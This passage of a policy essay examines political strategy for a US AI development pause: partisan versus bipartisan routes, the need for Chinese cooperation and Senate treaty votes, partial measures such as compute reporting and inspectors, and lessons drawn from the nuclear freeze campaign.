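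The same formula can compare a bipartisan law passed one year from now with a Democratic law passed three years from now. The earlier law would have an 80 percent chance of being in time, so the later one is the better bet only if it is about 1.6 times as likely to pass. That condition is easy to meet if almost nothing can pass under Trump. A deadline therefore rules out a slow, patient alliance like the one labor built, but it doesn't rule out waiting for one election. Advocates who expect dangerous systems before 2029 have little to gain from a party that can't govern until then.

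#### The need for other countries

A party can give its allies a tax cut or a judge without any foreign government's cooperation, but a lasting pause needs at least China to take part. If Chinese developers are a year behind, an American pause might provide about a year before they reach the level at which American companies stopped, or more if they depend on copying American work.

Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation between the two countries. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate with Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

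Unlike Reagan, a Democratic Congress could not negotiate an international agreement, because only a president can do that. A treaty would then need two-thirds of the Senate, including 11 Republicans, as a veto override would. A president can make less formal agreements without that vote, but the next president can usually drop them. Until 2029, anyone who wants an international pause has to persuade Trump or the people he listens to, and adoption by the Democrats could make that harder.

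Even if China agreed to a pause, a Democratic president might not be able to get the Senate to approve it. Republicans have often accused Democrats of being too soft on foreign rivals, and they could easily make the same accusation about a pause that began as a Democratic cause. This is a reason for advocates to seek some Republican support early, even if they expect Democrats to do most of the work.

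#### Partial wins

Labor wanted to repeal Taft-Hartley, but workers still benefited from a higher minimum wage. Supporters of most earlier causes could win such smaller gains while they waited for their main demand. It is less clear how much a partial measure would achieve for supporters of an AI pause, since a company required to test a dangerous system before release could still use it internally.

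Katja Grace, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for many years, is less worried about imperfect rules. She argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. Badly designed rules often slow development by accident, which she considers a small problem compared with doing too little. On this view, an awkward testing law is still worth having because the delay is useful.

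A weak law can relieve the pressure for a stronger one. Members of the House voted for a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983 and for the MX missile three weeks later. A testing law could similarly let legislators say they had dealt with AI and let companies present a passed test as official approval to continue.

Some partial wins would make a later pause easier. A government can't enforce a pause unless it knows who has enough computing power to violate it. A law that required companies to report large training runs, or gave a federal agency inspectors and the authority to stop a project, would put part of that enforcement in place. The nuclear freeze campaign left no such agency. Pause advocates who accept a compromise would do better to ask for inspectors than for another set of voluntary standards.

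### The dispute over taking sides

Advocates disagree about whether to seek the backing of one party. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks people worry too much about doing so. In a short post, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), he argues that when a politician takes up a popular issue, it "makes them look better and doesn't make the issue look worse". He points out that Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, a brand of license plate reader, many people on the right agreed with him while making clear that they disliked him.

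Lovely's examples are real, but they don't show that a pause could get the votes it needs. Critics of the tariffs got a president to abandon an unpopular policy, but pause advocates need members of the other party to vote for a new one, which is harder. Republican legislators also have to face primaries, unlike the people who agree with Sanders online. Environmental protection was popular in the 1970s, but Republican legislators gradually stopped voting for it after environmentalists joined the Democrats. That took decades, so Lovely could reply that a pause would be decided long before the same thing happened to it.

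He also wants to fund groups on the right that work on AI risk. This would give the cause partisan champions on both sides, so it isn't quite an argument for a party home. Such groups could speak to their own voters without agreeing with each other about anything else. The arrangement might be fragile, because each group would face pressure to attack the other at election time.

Grace makes a related case for going to the public. Some of her colleagues fear that mass politics would produce wild results, but she writes that "Getting the public involved is not very dangerous". People can get involved without joining a party, as they did in the freeze campaign for two years before Congress took up the freeze.

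In an earlier article, *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) credits that campaign's success to a simple, ambitious demand that applied to both superpowers, and notes that the campaign deliberately sought support beyond the left. Pacifists, retired admirals, unions and people who wanted a balanced budget worked together on it. He cites the historian Henry Maar, who considered religious groups its most important backers and called the National Conference of Catholic Bishops its "moral backbone". Churches could help a pause in the same way, because they reach conservatives who would ignore anything from Sanders.

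Some conservatives remember the freeze very differently. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Rothman (2026) mocked activists for choosing it as their model. Rothman repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the original freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Many on the right see the freeze as a campaign against Reagan that he was correct to resist. Activists who want Republican votes would probably do better to talk about the treaty Reagan signed.

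Irreplaceable says it wants every politician's endorsement for its three aims, "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". Its co-founder Alexander McCoy argues for staying out of party politics with the slogan "This is not left versus right. It's bottom versus top." The slogan fits the polls on regulation fairly well but fits the organization less well, since its partners are mostly progressive and it collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use. McCoy previously ran the left coalition at Humans First, the group that Irreplaceable succeeded.

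McCoy could fairly answer that a movement has to begin with people willing to join. The freeze campaign also began on the left and then won over voters in districts that Reagan carried. Irreplaceable could make its claim more credible by adding a few conservative churches or veterans' groups as partners before the 2028 campaign, when candidates in both parties will be deciding what to say about AI.
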